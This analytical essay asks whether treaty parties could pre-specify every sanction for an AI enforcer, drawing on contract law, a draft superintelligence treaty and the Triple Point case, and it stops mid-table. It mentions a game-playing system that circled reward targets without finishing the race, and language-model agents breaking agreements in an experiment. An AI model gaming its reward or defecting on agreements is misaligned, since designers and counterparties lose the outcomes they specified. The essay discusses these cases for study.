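# Can parties choose every sanction in advance and leave an AI enforcer nothing to decide?

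## The proposal, and what a list of sanctions would have to settle

An AI guarantor is a proposed third party that would enforce agreements between others, such as states, companies or individuals. It is usually imagined as an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human institution. It would have enough power to ensure that breaking an agreement left a party worse off, and it would have no policies of its own. Courts already do something like this for private contracts, but nobody does it for the great powers because no stronger body stands above them. Much of the interest in AI guarantors comes from the lack of such an enforcer.

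When a party breaks its word, an enforcer has to apply a remedy, such as a payment, a sanction, a suspension of rights, or an order to perform. An enforcer that picks the remedy itself starts to look like a ruler. To avoid this, the parties could pick every remedy in advance and leave the enforcer only to apply their list. Whether a list can leave the enforcer nothing to decide is an old problem in contract law and economics, and states and firms have tried versions of this approach many times without AI.

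### Where the idea comes from

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. He added that a superintelligent machine in that position might be almost undetectable in daily life and act only as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as security.

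The case for giving such an enforcer hard power starts with why rivals go to war. Fighting is costly, so there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer, even when one is almost sure to win. Rivals fight anyway, partly because they conceal and misstate their strength, and partly because neither can guarantee how it will act later. A country that disarms first has only its neighbour's promise not to take advantage. Within a state, people can make binding promises by signing contracts that the state will enforce. An AI in control of weapons might enforce agreements between states in the same way, if there were strong guarantees that it would follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely. No human institution can offer such guarantees.

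This would work only if AI systems could construct the deal and political leaders trusted them. Both conditions are open to doubt. Inspecting a model's internals does not by itself reveal how it will behave, and every tool for checking the model must also be checked. Supporters answer that the deal only has to be better than the alternative, which might be war or falling hopelessly behind within months. Even if they are right, the settlement would reflect the balance of power on the day it was signed.

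Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a more detailed version. The essay is about deals that people might strike before artificial general intelligence (AGI) transforms the economy, and its main example is a bargain between the United States and China while neither knows which will come out ahead. Suppose each has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1, and each cares about the order of magnitude of what it holds. The gamble is then worth as much to either side as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each of them 5,000, so both gain a great deal by agreeing. But if one later pulls ahead, it could take nearly everything by defecting, and damage to its reputation will not stop it.

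Forethought suggests several ways of holding the deal together. In one, the two powers jointly build an impartial military strong enough to deter defection, and AI systems control it, enforce the terms and otherwise maintain order. This has never been feasible with human commanders, because a military strong enough to be a credible enforcer is also the most valuable thing to capture. AI controllers might be different, since the two sides would design their motivations together and could in principle make them tamper-proof and easy to verify. The author is "fairly unsure" that such a deal is possible, though more hopeful than not.

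These designs need judgment from the start. For private deals, Forethought imagines the parties relying on an AI arbitrator to judge which of their conditions have been met. It also considers a catch-all clause that would void a deal if some agreed future model concluded that the deal was ill-conceived, and asks who would adjudicate and how they would tell a real mistake at signing from later regret. In another of its mechanisms, each side hands retaliation to its own AI systems, which could meet a small defection with "an appropriately sized response", though somebody would have to decide what size is appropriate.

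### Why the size of a sanction is a matter of policy

Suppose states A and B agree to cap some weapon. Breaking the cap on purpose is worth 10 a year to A and costs B 30. If A tries to comply, it still breaks the cap by accident one year in ten, which gains A nothing and costs B the same 30. Detection is certain, and the sanction burdens A without compensating B. On average, the yearly results are these:

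| Sanction | What A does | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | breaks the cap on purpose | +5 | −30 |
| 15 | complies, apart from accidents | −1.5 | −3 |
| 150 | complies, apart from accidents | −15 | −3 |

The table leaves out whatever A gains from B's restraint, though that gain is why A might sign. The treaty gives B nothing at a sanction of 5 and most of what it wanted at 15. Raising the sanction to 150 does no more for B, and A loses ten times as much, perhaps enough that A would not have signed. An enforcer that picks the figure therefore decides what the agreement is worth to each side, even if it means to be fair.

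The enforcer cannot avoid this choice by looking for the efficient figure either. Any sanction above about 11.1 stops deliberate breach. That is slightly more than the 10 that A gains from breach, because A sometimes incurs the sanction even when it tries to comply. Above that point, the choice of figure mostly determines who bears the risk of accidents. Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, points out that some of the more common gaps in contracts, such as a missing price, are purely about distribution, so no single term makes the parties jointly best off. He explores filling such gaps in favour of the party with more bargaining power, which would put a weaker state at a disadvantage.

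Some experimental evidence suggests that pressure against breach changes both conduct and payoffs. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had pairs of language-model agents negotiate a catering contract and then perform it over several weeks, with changing prices, spoilage and lost deliveries. The agents broke their agreements with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 per cent of episodes, even when compliance was easy. Prompts that told them not to defect, or that set out institutional incentives against it, reduced the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. The agents' own gains also fell significantly. This is weak evidence about treaties, because prompting software is very different from sanctioning states, but it points in the same direction as the arithmetic.

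The natural reply is to take the choice of sanction away from the guarantor. The parties would fix every sanction before any breach, ideally while neither knows which of them will commit one, and the guarantor would look up the sanction that applies.

### A late oven

Suppose a restaurant orders an oven, due on 1 March. Under the contract, the supplier pays £100 for each day of delay and repairs the oven free of charge if it arrives defective. These two provisions form a remedy menu, which is a list agreed before any breach that matches remedies to kinds of breach. Each entry has a trigger, the condition that must hold before the entry applies. The first entry's trigger is delivery after 1 March, and the second's is a defect on arrival.

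Suppose the oven arrives on 28 February without its gas connector, which follows on 9 March. The restaurant wants £800 for eight days of delay. The supplier says the oven was delivered on time with a small defect that has since been repaired. Deciding which entry an event falls under is classification. Here it depends on interpretation, which is deciding what the agreed words mean for a given event, because "delivered" may or may not cover an oven that nobody can light. Although the parties fixed both remedies precisely, someone reading the contract must still decide whether to award the £800.

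A gap is an event or question that the menu doesn't cover. If the supplier arrives on the right day but the restaurant is locked, neither entry applies. The law then usually supplies a default rule, which applies when the parties have said nothing, and scholars disagree about what these rules should aim to achieve.

Override is a separate power, which lets the enforcer refuse to apply a remedy that the parties did agree on. If the contract had set the charge at £50,000 a day, a court might decline to award it even though both sides had signed. A guarantor with no power of override would apply every sanction on the list, including any set by mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says that AI agents that act on complex conditions could help with incomplete contracts, but that the same power to commit could prevent recourse when the stakes are high, or make extortion easier.

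### Why menus run out

An incomplete contract does not specify what should happen in every situation that can arise. The economist Jean Tirole complained in *Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that the literature had no clear definition of the term, then set out the three reasons economists usually give for why contracts are incomplete. Parties cannot foresee every event. Even if they could, writing all the events down might cost too much. And they must leave out terms that a court could not understand or that depend on facts it could not verify.

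Tirole thought the argument about foresight was weaker than it looks. Parties who can work out what a deal might be worth to them sometimes don't need to describe events in advance. In his example, a firm hires a researcher to produce an invention that nobody can yet describe. Under the contract, the researcher describes the invention once it exists, and the firm either buys it at the agreed price or refuses it and pays nothing. This works as well as a full description in advance would, provided the parties cannot renegotiate. If they can, the firm may refuse a good invention and then bargain the price down to half the invention's value.

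Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, later argued that a designer who writes a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour, is in much the same position as someone drafting a contract. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system with points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also gave a longer list of reasons why contracts are incomplete. People leave terms out because they expect to renegotiate, want a better-informed adjudicator to fill them in, or would have to reveal something they would rather hide. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, have since restated the comparison for language models.

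Two of the examples from 2018 apply directly to a guarantor. In one, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete until a hurricane wipes out the crop. In the other, a worker paid by the box walks around a vase in her way, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. A guarantor that followed its menu of sanctions as literally as the robot follows its reward would penalise the pea farmer. If it instead read the menu as the worker reads her contract, it might excuse him, but it would be drawing on norms that nobody had put on the list. Literal reading does avoid some judgment, but it produces results that neither side wanted.

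A superintelligent enforcer would help most with drafting, since it could write thousands of entries in very little time. Present systems do not do this unprompted. The agents that Sajja and Zimmermann tested failed to add useful contingency clauses unless a prompt told them to. But if the menu grows so long that no minister has read it, then in practice whoever drafted it chose the sanctions, and if the guarantor drafted it, the original worry returns.

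There would also be fewer facts that outsiders cannot verify, since an outside guarantor with better sensors and better inference could verify more. Some would remain, because a menu entry might depend on things no sensor records, such as what a government intended or what would have happened without the breach.

It is harder to say how well a superintelligence could provide for unforeseen events. It would foresee more than people do, but it would also be writing rules for a world in which other AI systems keep inventing things. It might do better at working out afterwards what the parties would have agreed. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to choose among four outcomes of a dispute that the term would settle. Lay readers recovered the hidden term about half the time, experienced lawyers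 59 per cent of the time, and language models 88 per cent of the time. The models were nearly perfect where the term was commercially normal and right about 60 per cent of the time where it was idiosyncratic. A settlement between nuclear powers would have few precedents, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how well today's models would fill its gaps, though a superintelligence would presumably do better.

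In the experiment, however, the parties had agreed on an answer that could be found. Arbel and Hoffman point out that contracts are sometimes silent because the parties never thought of the event, sometimes because they judged a term not worth drafting, and sometimes because they knew they disagreed and signed anyway. They reserve the name "true gaps" for the last kind, where the parties had no common intention, and argue that such gaps are rarer than scholars have supposed. More intelligence does not help with a true gap, since there is no agreement to discover.

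### What counts as judgment

A choice is a substantive judgment if competent, honest enforcers could disagree about it given the same text and facts, and if the difference changes who bears a cost. The oven without its connector meets both conditions. Counting the days from 1 March to 9 March fails the first, because although £800 depends on the count, everyone who counts correctly gets eight. Careful readers may disagree about whether an email is "written notice", but that choice fails the second condition if a letter arrived the same morning, because nobody gains or loses by the answer.

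Consistent answers are not enough to pass the test, because a single guarantor might give the same answer every time, and copies of it would agree with one another, even if the text did not require that answer. Arbel and Hoffman found that their models' errors were strongly correlated, and they warn that a panel of models offers replication more than independent verification. Instructions on how to read the menu do not settle the matter either, because someone must interpret the instructions. The contract scholar David Charny, whom Arbel and Hoffman quote, wrote that "no text can completely specify its own means of interpretation."

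A guarantor that makes only the judgments the parties consented to may still make substantive ones. The restaurant and its supplier, for example, could have named a retired chef they both trust to settle any argument about what "delivered" means. They would have consented to the chef making that ruling, but the chef would still be deciding who gets the £800.

Some theorists also defend gap-filling by appeal to consent. Barnett (1992), in *The Sound of Silence*, argued that default rules can be reconciled with consent as the basis of contract, because parties who stay silent against a known background rule may consent indirectly to its use. In a later essay, *Contract Is Not Promise; Contract Is Consent*, he observed that Charles Fried, who grounded contract in the morality of promising, had admitted that promises cannot explain the content of most gap-fillers. On this view, the parties need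 not have promised the missing term, so long as they agreed to be legally bound. A guarantor could base its authority on the same kind of consent, but it could not then describe itself as merely carrying out the parties' choices. The voiding clause that Forethought raises as a possibility is an extreme case, because the parties would consent to it in full, yet the model that applied it could undo the whole deal.

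Consent can also be weak. Arbel and Hoffman imagine contracts that name an AI model to fill gaps, and parties who run the draft through that model before they sign. One side likes the model's prediction, while the other dislikes it but keeps quiet because raising the point might cost more than the deal is worth. Both then sign. Arbel and Hoffman leave open whether a court should hold the reluctant party to the prediction, and they call the normative work that judges would face in such cases "irreducible".

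## A draft treaty on superintelligence, fitted with a full list of sanctions

A guarantor would need an agreement to enforce. One of the more detailed drafts available is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. Under its fifteen articles, states would halt progress towards superintelligence until somebody can build it safely. The draft doesn't involve an AI guarantor, but it is a good test because it specifies exactly what states must not do and is vague about the penalties for violations. Adding the missing list of sanctions shows how much an enforcer would still have to decide.

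### Exact duties and open-ended responses

The main duty is to cap training, the process that adjusts a model's internal numbers, or parameters, until it performs well. Training is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. No state may conduct or permit a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a little less than developers had used for models near the frontier in August 2025. A lower cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of a model after its main training has ended. Any run above 10²² FLOP needs a report in advance and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps prevent disputes about wording, and they cite the 150-kiloton limit that the United States and the Soviet Union placed on underground nuclear tests in 1974.

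Under Article XI of the draft, a state that suspects another of cheating notifies it, and the accused state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this does not resolve the matter, the complaint can go to an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. If the Council finds a violation, it may demand extra monitoring or restrictions, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These are only examples, so the Council could also choose something else or do nothing. The draft does not specify which response applies to which kind of breach, or how much hardware a state should lose.

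The Council may also be unable to act against one of its founders. All "proactive" decisions require consensus, and the draft doesn't bar an accused member from taking part. A finding that China had broken the cap would therefore need China's agreement if it counts as a "proactive" decision, a term the draft doesn't define.

If the Council is deadlocked, a state can turn to Article XII. A state with "credible evidence" that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement may take Protective Actions that are "necessary and proportionate". These range from cyber sabotage to military attacks on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, the state should first try milder measures such as trade sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The state judges its own evidence and chooses the measure, and the Council reviews the choice afterwards. If the Council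 finds the action excessive, it returns to the open list in Article XI to choose a response.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is another version of the treaty. Its list of possible responses to a breach is almost word for word the same, but a Council of fifteen chooses among them, usually by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and elected states fill the other ten. Eight votes could therefore impose a penalty on the United States or China that either might have blocked in a Council of two, so the voting rule may determine whether the state in breach loses anything.

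Both versions leave many details to be decided later. Annexes would define AI chips more precisely and describe how inspectors monitor a training run. The head of the agreement's technical body can change the caps at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Many of the numbers in the version from If Anyone Builds It are guesses, according to its notes.

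A few provisions come closer to a fixed sanction. A state that withdraws must give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. A state must also switch off any AI hardware for which the technical body decides that verification cannot give "sufficient assurance". The consequence in this second case is fixed, but officials still have to judge when it applies.

Such vagueness about enforcement is common in this literature. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes two approaches in existing proposals. In one, a violation might lead to sanctions or escalation to the Security Council, as under most other treaties. In the other, states hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them.

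### A menu of eighteen sanctions

The following list of sanctions is an invented example, not part of the MIRI draft. Suppose an AI guarantor takes over enforcement from the Council, and the parties give it a sanction for every breach of the two training caps. They grade each breach by its gravity, the state's intent and the state's record. A breach is minor if the run was up to twice its cap, serious if it was up to ten times the cap, and grave if it was larger. It is also classed as accidental or deliberate, and as the state's first, second or later breach within ten years.

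The guarantor sanctions the state by switching off a percentage of its AI chips for a year. Scher and colleagues list remote deactivation among the possible tools for monitoring chips, so the guarantor might be able to do this without an army.

| Gravity and intent | First breach | Second breach | Third or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, accidental | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Minor, deliberate | 5% | 10% | 20% |
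| Serious, accidental | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Serious, deliberate | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| Grave, accidental | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Grave, deliberate | 25% | 50% | 100% |

The parties have now chosen every sanction, and for many breaches the list would work well. Suppose a state with a clean record secretly trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and inspectors find the minister's signed order to break the cap. For a deliberate first breach at thirty times the cap, the list requires the guarantor to switch off 25 per cent of the state's chips. Any honest enforcer would reach the same figure, even if it thought 25 per cent was far too low.

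### One model trained in two countries

In a harder case, a company based in state A trains a model there with 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the cap. It then sends the model to its data centre in state B and trains it with another 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the same mixture of data. The company planned this from the start to stay under the cap in each country. Each government reported the work on its own soil in advance, and inspectors approved both parts without connecting them. Officials in B knew where the model came from, but officials in A didn't know that training would continue abroad. Three years earlier, a university in A had gone slightly over the cap by mistake. Nobody disputes these facts.

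The guarantor must decide how many training runs there were before it can look up a sanction. The draft defines a run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", but does not say when one run ends and another begins. If the move to B only paused the run, there was one run of 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which broke the cap. If the move ended the run, there were two runs, each within the cap, and no entry on the menu applies.

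The work in B might also count as post-training, which the draft defines as a training run after a model's pre-training. The cap would then be 10²³, and the work in B exceeded it ninefold. But pre-training covers the learning of general patterns before any adaptation to particular tasks, and the model was arguably still doing that in B. Scher and colleagues explain in the commentary that they meant the lower cap for models built before the agreement took effect, yet the article itself covers any post-training. The guarantor would have to decide whether to follow the article's wording or its stated purpose.

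The grade of gravity depends on these answers. A single run at 1.8 times the cap is a minor breach, while post-training at nine times its cap is a serious one. The guarantor has to decide what the run was and which cap applied before it can divide the run's size by the cap, so grading gravity is not the plain arithmetic it seemed to be when the parties agreed the menu.

The guarantor must next decide which state is responsible. Article IV forbids a state to permit an excessive run by anyone "within its jurisdiction". The company is based in A, the running total passed the cap in B, and neither state hosted more than 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues address cross-border work only for banned research, where a state breaches the agreement by funding, hosting or supervising any part of it. They also forbid states to break up clusters of chips to escape monitoring. Article IV has no such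 rule for training runs, and the guarantor could treat the omission as permission or as an oversight. If it holds both states responsible, it must also decide whether each receives the full sanction or they share one.

Intent is no easier to judge. The company split the training on purpose, but the menu penalises states. The guarantor would have to decide whether the company's plan counts as A's, and whether B acted deliberately if its officials knew what was happening but may have thought it lawful. It would also have to decide how much weight to give the inspectors' approvals, since each covered only half of the work. Under a literal reading of the menu, this is A's second breach and its sanction doubles, because of an earlier breach involving a university that had nothing to do with the company.

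Some of the possible outcomes are these:

| How the guarantor reads the event | A loses | B loses |
|---|---|---|
| Two lawful runs | 0 | 0 |
| One run, accidental, both states responsible | 2% | 1% |
| One run, deliberate, both states responsible | 10% | 5% |
| One run, deliberate, A alone responsible | 10% | 0 |
| Post-training, accidental, B alone responsible | 0 | 3% |
| Post-training, deliberate, B alone responsible | 0 | 15% |

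The parties set every percentage in their list of sanctions, but a competent lawyer could argue for any of the rows. Choosing a row is a substantive judgment because it determines whether A, B, both or neither loses computing power.

The menu might not cover the event at all. Under Article VIII, restricted research includes work on training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the caps. If the guarantor decides that the company's plan was research of this kind, and the technical body has banned such research, the plan breaches a different article, and none of the eighteen entries applies. Under a rule of "no entry, no sanction", neither state would then be sanctioned, but that outcome would still depend on how the guarantor classified the plan.

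### Twelve facts and eighteen entries

A simple count suggests that the problem goes well beyond split runs. The right outcome in this case might reasonably depend on twelve yes-or-no facts:

- whether the same model moved between the sites
- whether one company controlled both sites
- whether the training data changed
- whether the company adapted the model to a particular task between the two parts
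- whether the company planned the split in advance
- whether A's government knew of the plan
- whether B's government knew of it
- whether both governments reported their part
- whether inspectors approved both parts
- whether the inspectors had full information
- whether the company stopped when challenged
- whether either state had an earlier breach on its record

Twelve such yes-or-no facts can combine in 2¹² = 4,096 ways, so each of the eighteen entries has to cover about 228 situations on average.

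This does not by itself show that the enforcer needs judgment. A fixed fine for speeding covers many different journeys, and it works because the officer looks only at the speed. The menu could work the same way if the parties told the guarantor to ignore everything except, say, the FLOP used at each site. But they graded breaches by intent because they cared about some of the other facts. Whoever applies a word like "deliberate" has to reduce many facts to one answer. Although the parties have fixed the sanctions, deciding which entry an event falls under still takes judgment.

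They could instead write a separate entry for each of the 4,096 situations. Each additional fact doubles the list, so twenty facts need just over a million entries and thirty need more than a billion. A superintelligence might well produce such a list, but many of the facts on it would still need interpreting. "Controlled", for example, could mean owning most of the shares, giving the orders or paying the bills. The parties could break the word down into simpler facts, which would lengthen the list again. Sometimes this would lead to a measurement that nobody disputes, but it could also lead to a question such as what B's officials understood when they signed a form, and it is hard to see what simpler fact would settle that.

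The other option is to drop the distinctions that cause trouble. Finke considers a similar choice in asking when states should loosen a cap on AI training. The condition for loosening it should be unambiguous and track the real level of risk, but these aims generally conflict because progress in safety research is hard to measure unambiguously. Sanctions involve the same trade-off. If the menu ignored intent, the guarantor would never need to determine what anyone in B knew, but accidents would incur the same sanction as deliberate cheating, as they did under the weapons cap.

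Under the MIRI draft, states must assume that any AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation was aimed at creating superintelligence, so they do not have to investigate motives. But this means that a university that went 1 per cent over the cap by mistake would appear to meet a main condition for Protective Actions. Its main protection against a military strike would be the requirement that any response be necessary and proportionate, so more would depend on how states judged proportion.

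### Whether an AI could write a long enough list

Perhaps human drafters fall short only because they run out of time and patience, and AI systems could do much better. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, makes a case for far longer treaties. Its central proposal is for treaty-following AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, which states would deploy for work such as logistics or intelligence. Each agent would generally obey its government but refuse to do anything that breached a designated treaty. Before acting, it would identify the relevant provisions, estimate how likely the action was to breach them, and refuse if the risk was above an acceptable level.

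This differs from a guarantor because the restraint is built into each state's own agents, not imposed by a third party. The hope is that states could then rely on one another's compliance even if inspections were less intrusive and so exposed fewer military secrets. A state would also find it harder to let its agents break a treaty and then deny having ordered it. If the agents worked as intended, many breaches would never happen, so nobody would need to choose sanctions for them. *Treaty-Following AI* concedes that today's agents are probably too unreliable for this.

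The argument for a long treaty is that AI agents can read very long texts. Since mid-2023, the amount of text that the leading language models can take in at once has grown about thirtyfold a year. A treaty written for AI readers could therefore set separate obligations for individual military bases, data centres or undersea cables. It could also give different states different duties and include rules that apply only if some future technology appears. Before signing the treaty, drafters could search their own text for loopholes and add a response to each one they found.

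That last step would probably have caught the split training run. Scher and colleagues had already thought of split research and split chip clusters, and an AI looking for ways around the cap would surely try splitting the training as well. The parties could then add a clause that counts all training of the same model as one run, wherever it happens, and holds the state hosting the part that crosses the cap responsible. With that clause, the guarantor would find one minor breach, by B. Similar clauses could settle the questions about intent and the inspectors' approval. A long treaty can therefore do much of what its supporters want in the cases that drafters foresee, because the parties make the hard choices themselves.

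However, the new clause can conflict with the original draft's rule on post-training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 0.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP and releases it publicly. A small firm in another country then adapts it with a further 0.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The original draft allows this if the inspectors approve, because the firm's work is post-training and uses less than 10²³ FLOP. Under the new clause, the same work completes a run of 1.01 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over the main cap. Unless the parties notice the conflict and add a rule of priority, the guarantor has to decide which provision applies, and so whether the firm's state loses any chips.

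*Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that longer texts could contain more ambiguity, incoherence and conflict, and that a state might create some of the conflicts on purpose. If one state had much better AI than the other, it could presumably hide a conflict that the weaker side's lawyers would miss and rely on it after signing.

AI could help find these conflicts too. A treaty with 1,000 clauses has 499,500 pairs of clauses, which is too many for a delegation to compare but not for a computer. This should work well for clauses that contradict each other on facts the drafters have described, such as the two rules about post-training. It is less promising for conflicts that arise only in circumstances neither clause mentions.

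Listing every case in advance is also politically difficult. Negotiators may lack the time or staff, and each extra case is one more thing for them to disagree about. Some agreements exist only because the parties kept the terms general.

The hardest cases for a long list are those that depend on facts nobody thought to include. The MIRI draft relies heavily on the amount of computation used in training. Its definition of a training run covers processes that optimise a model's parameters, but not better ways of prompting a finished model. Scher and colleagues recognise that such methods could make an old model perform much better, and they see early signs that progress may come to depend less on huge training runs.

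Suppose a state discovers how to make an approved model far more capable by having it keep notes on its own work, without changing its parameters. This would count as ordinary use of the model even under a list of sanctions with a million entries about training runs, so no sanction would apply. Yet Article I says states must not permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). The new method might well do that, but none of the treaty's numerical limits determines whether it does.

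Scher and colleagues chose broad wording partly because they expect that a ban on machine learning alone would encourage researchers to look for other routes to superintelligence. A general clause like Article I can cover things the drafters never imagined, but someone has to decide, after the event, that it covers them. With a longer list, the guarantor needs such a clause less often, but the parties can't do without one unless they are willing to allow every danger that isn't listed. *Treaty-Following AI* likewise accepts that nobody can write a complete contract.

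Finke expects organisations with money at stake to put substantial effort into meeting an agreement's conditions, whatever those conditions were meant to achieve. The same incentives would draw states and companies towards whatever a long list omits, so unlisted events would be more common than if events occurred at random. A state looking for a gap also has an advantage over the drafter, even if both have superintelligent help, because it can study the finished text and use technology that didn't exist when the parties signed it.

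The parties could keep adding entries as gaps appear. Finke recommends something similar for loosening the cap, with a new organisation that would start work when the agreement begins and specify the conditions later. For sanctions, this would at least leave the new choices to a body that answers to the parties and not to the guarantor. But a new entry either comes too late to cover the event that revealed the gap or applies retrospectively to a state that did not know the sanction when it acted.

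Under the MIRI draft, new entries would also need the Council's approval, because only the Council can adopt amendments, and only by consensus. The United States or China could therefore veto an entry that would close a gap it was benefiting from. All the other parties can recommend changes but have no vote on them, so they could face sanctions that only the United States and China had chosen.

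## A late software project: how English courts read and police agreed damages

Businesses put agreed sanctions into contracts long before anyone proposed an AI treaty, and court records show how those sanctions worked in practice. The usual form is a liquidated damages clause, which fixes a sum or a rate, such as the £100 a day for a late oven, that one party must pay for a stated breach. Such clauses are common in construction and engineering contracts because customers struggle to prove what a delay cost them, and suppliers want to know in advance how much they could owe. English courts decide what these clauses mean, and occasionally refuse to enforce one even when its meaning is clear.

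### Damages with no end date

In *Triple Point Technology, Inc v PTT Public Company Ltd* (2021), the UK Supreme Court ended a six-year dispute over a late software project. PTT, a state-owned Thai petrochemicals company, had hired the American firm Triple Point in 2013 to supply a commodities trading system, with the first phase priced at $6.92 million. They negotiated for six or seven months, and their contract was 507 pages long.

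If Triple Point delivered work late and PTT had not caused the delay, Triple Point had to pay 0.1 per cent of the undelivered work for each day from the due date "up to the date PTT accepts such work". Triple Point finished the first two stages 149 days late, and PTT accepted them and paid $1,038,000 for them. The clause worked well for those stages. Triple Point owed 0.1 per cent of $1,038,000, or $1,038, for each day of delay, which came to $154,662.

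The parties then disputed further payments. Triple Point stopped work in May 2014, and PTT ended the contract in March 2015. Triple Point never finished the other seven stages of the first phase or any of the nine stages of the second, so PTT never accepted them. Acceptance should have ended the daily charge.

PTT read the phrase about acceptance only as setting when the charge stopped. On that reading, the charge ran on each piece of late work until the contract ended, and Triple Point would owe $3,459,278.40 for 3,220 days of delay. That total is far longer than the contract lasted because several stages were late at once. Triple Point later argued that the clause covered only work that PTT eventually accepted, so it would owe $154,662. Some judges had read similar clauses to mean that the charge kept running after termination until a replacement contractor finished the job, but PTT did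 not ask for that.

The parties had agreed the rate, the formula and the due dates. One reading still produced 22 times as much as the other.

Howells, in *Triple Point Technology Inc v PTT Public Company Limited [2021] UKSC 29*, recalls that at the trial in 2017 Triple Point did not dispute that the clause applied after a termination. James Howells was PTT's barrister, so he is not a neutral witness, but the Supreme Court also noted that Triple Point raised the point only orally on appeal. The trial judge awarded PTT the full $3,459,278.40.

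In 2019 the Court of Appeal adopted the narrow reading. Sir Rupert Jackson relied partly on a little-known Scottish case from 1913, in which the House of Lords had held that a similar clause applied only if the builder finished late. He also thought it might be artificial to split a customer's losses into a daily rate before termination and ordinary damages afterwards. A court awards ordinary damages when the parties have not fixed a sum, and the customer must prove the loss.

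The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed this. Lord Leggatt argued that the clause's wording set only two conditions for the charge, lateness and the absence of fault by PTT, and did not require acceptance. He also argued that the narrow reading would give a badly late supplier an incentive to abandon the job, because it would then escape the whole charge. Letting the charge run until a replacement finished would have the opposite problem, because the original supplier would pay for delays it could not control.

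Lord Leggatt was wary of trusting his own sense of what businesses want. He asked Triple Point's lawyers to find a standard contract that made the daily charge depend on completion. They produced a well-known engineering form, but it made the charge payable up to termination, as PTT said it should be.

Lady Arden, who gave the leading judgment, reasoned that parties to an English contract know the background law, under which a daily charge stops when the contract ends and ordinary damages take over, so they need not write this down. She read the phrase as if it said "up to the date (if any)" that PTT accepted the work. Lawyers at the firm BCLP thought this reading strained, and wondered whether an American software company would have known what the construction industry regarded as the orthodox position (*Third time lucky*, 2021).

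That doubt matters more for a guarantor than for a court. Lady Arden and Lord Leggatt both supplemented the clause with rules and habits familiar from thousands of earlier contracts. Perhaps Triple Point consented to them indirectly by choosing English law, as Barnett's account of silence would suggest. States that agree to cap AI training would have no standard form and very little settled practice, so a guarantor would have to find its background rules elsewhere or make them up.

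### One word worth $13.6 million

A much larger sum depended on a different clause, Article 12.3, which capped Triple Point's total liability at the price it had received for the work involved, $1,038,000. The cap did not apply to liability resulting from "fraud, negligence, gross negligence or wilful misconduct".

The trial judge found that Triple Point had planned the project carelessly and supplied too few qualified staff, and so had broken its promise in article 12.1 to use reasonable skill and care. English lawyers call this negligence, but they use the same word for a tort, a wrong that the law recognises whether or not the parties have a contract. PTT could recover all its losses if the exception covered careless breach of contract, but if it covered only separate torts, the cap would still limit what PTT could recover.

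Lord Sales, with whom Lord Hodge agreed, thought the exception had to be narrow. Almost everything Triple Point did under the contract was a "service", and its core duty was to perform services with care, so a cap that did not apply to careless breaches would protect it from very little. He also pointed out that "gross negligence" would be redundant in a list that already included every careless breach. As an example of a separate tort, he imagined a trainer who is given remote access to a PTT employee's computer, agrees to fix an unrelated fault and damages the system.

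Lady Arden, Lord Leggatt and Lord Burrows gave "negligence" its ordinary legal meaning. In their view, article 12.3 dealt only with liability under the contract, so an exception for wrongs outside the contract would have no effect. They thought the cap would still have a use because Triple Point had made some promises that did not depend on care, such as supplying software free of defects. Triple Point's standard licence had a similar exception without the word "negligence", which suggested to them that somebody had added it on purpose. Lord Leggatt conceded that their reading made "gross negligence" redundant, but he thought that redundant words in commercial contracts prove little.

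Each reading therefore leaves some of the agreed words with little or no effect. The trial judge and all three judges in the Court of Appeal had also taken the narrow view. Across the three courts, six of the nine judges who considered the question would have kept the cap, but the other three prevailed because they were the majority in the highest court.

The courts also had to decide whether the daily charge for delay counted towards the cap. The trial judge held that it did not, while both higher courts held that it did. Under the Court of Appeal's ruling, as Fenwick Elliott's *Triple Point* explains, PTT's other losses had already used up the cap, so it could recover nothing extra for delay. Those other losses came to $11,204,756.78, nearly all of it the cost of a replacement system. The results were these:

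| Court | Charge for delay | Effect of the cap | Total for PTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial court, 2017 | $3,459,278.40 | limits the other losses to $1,038,000 | $4,497,278.40 |
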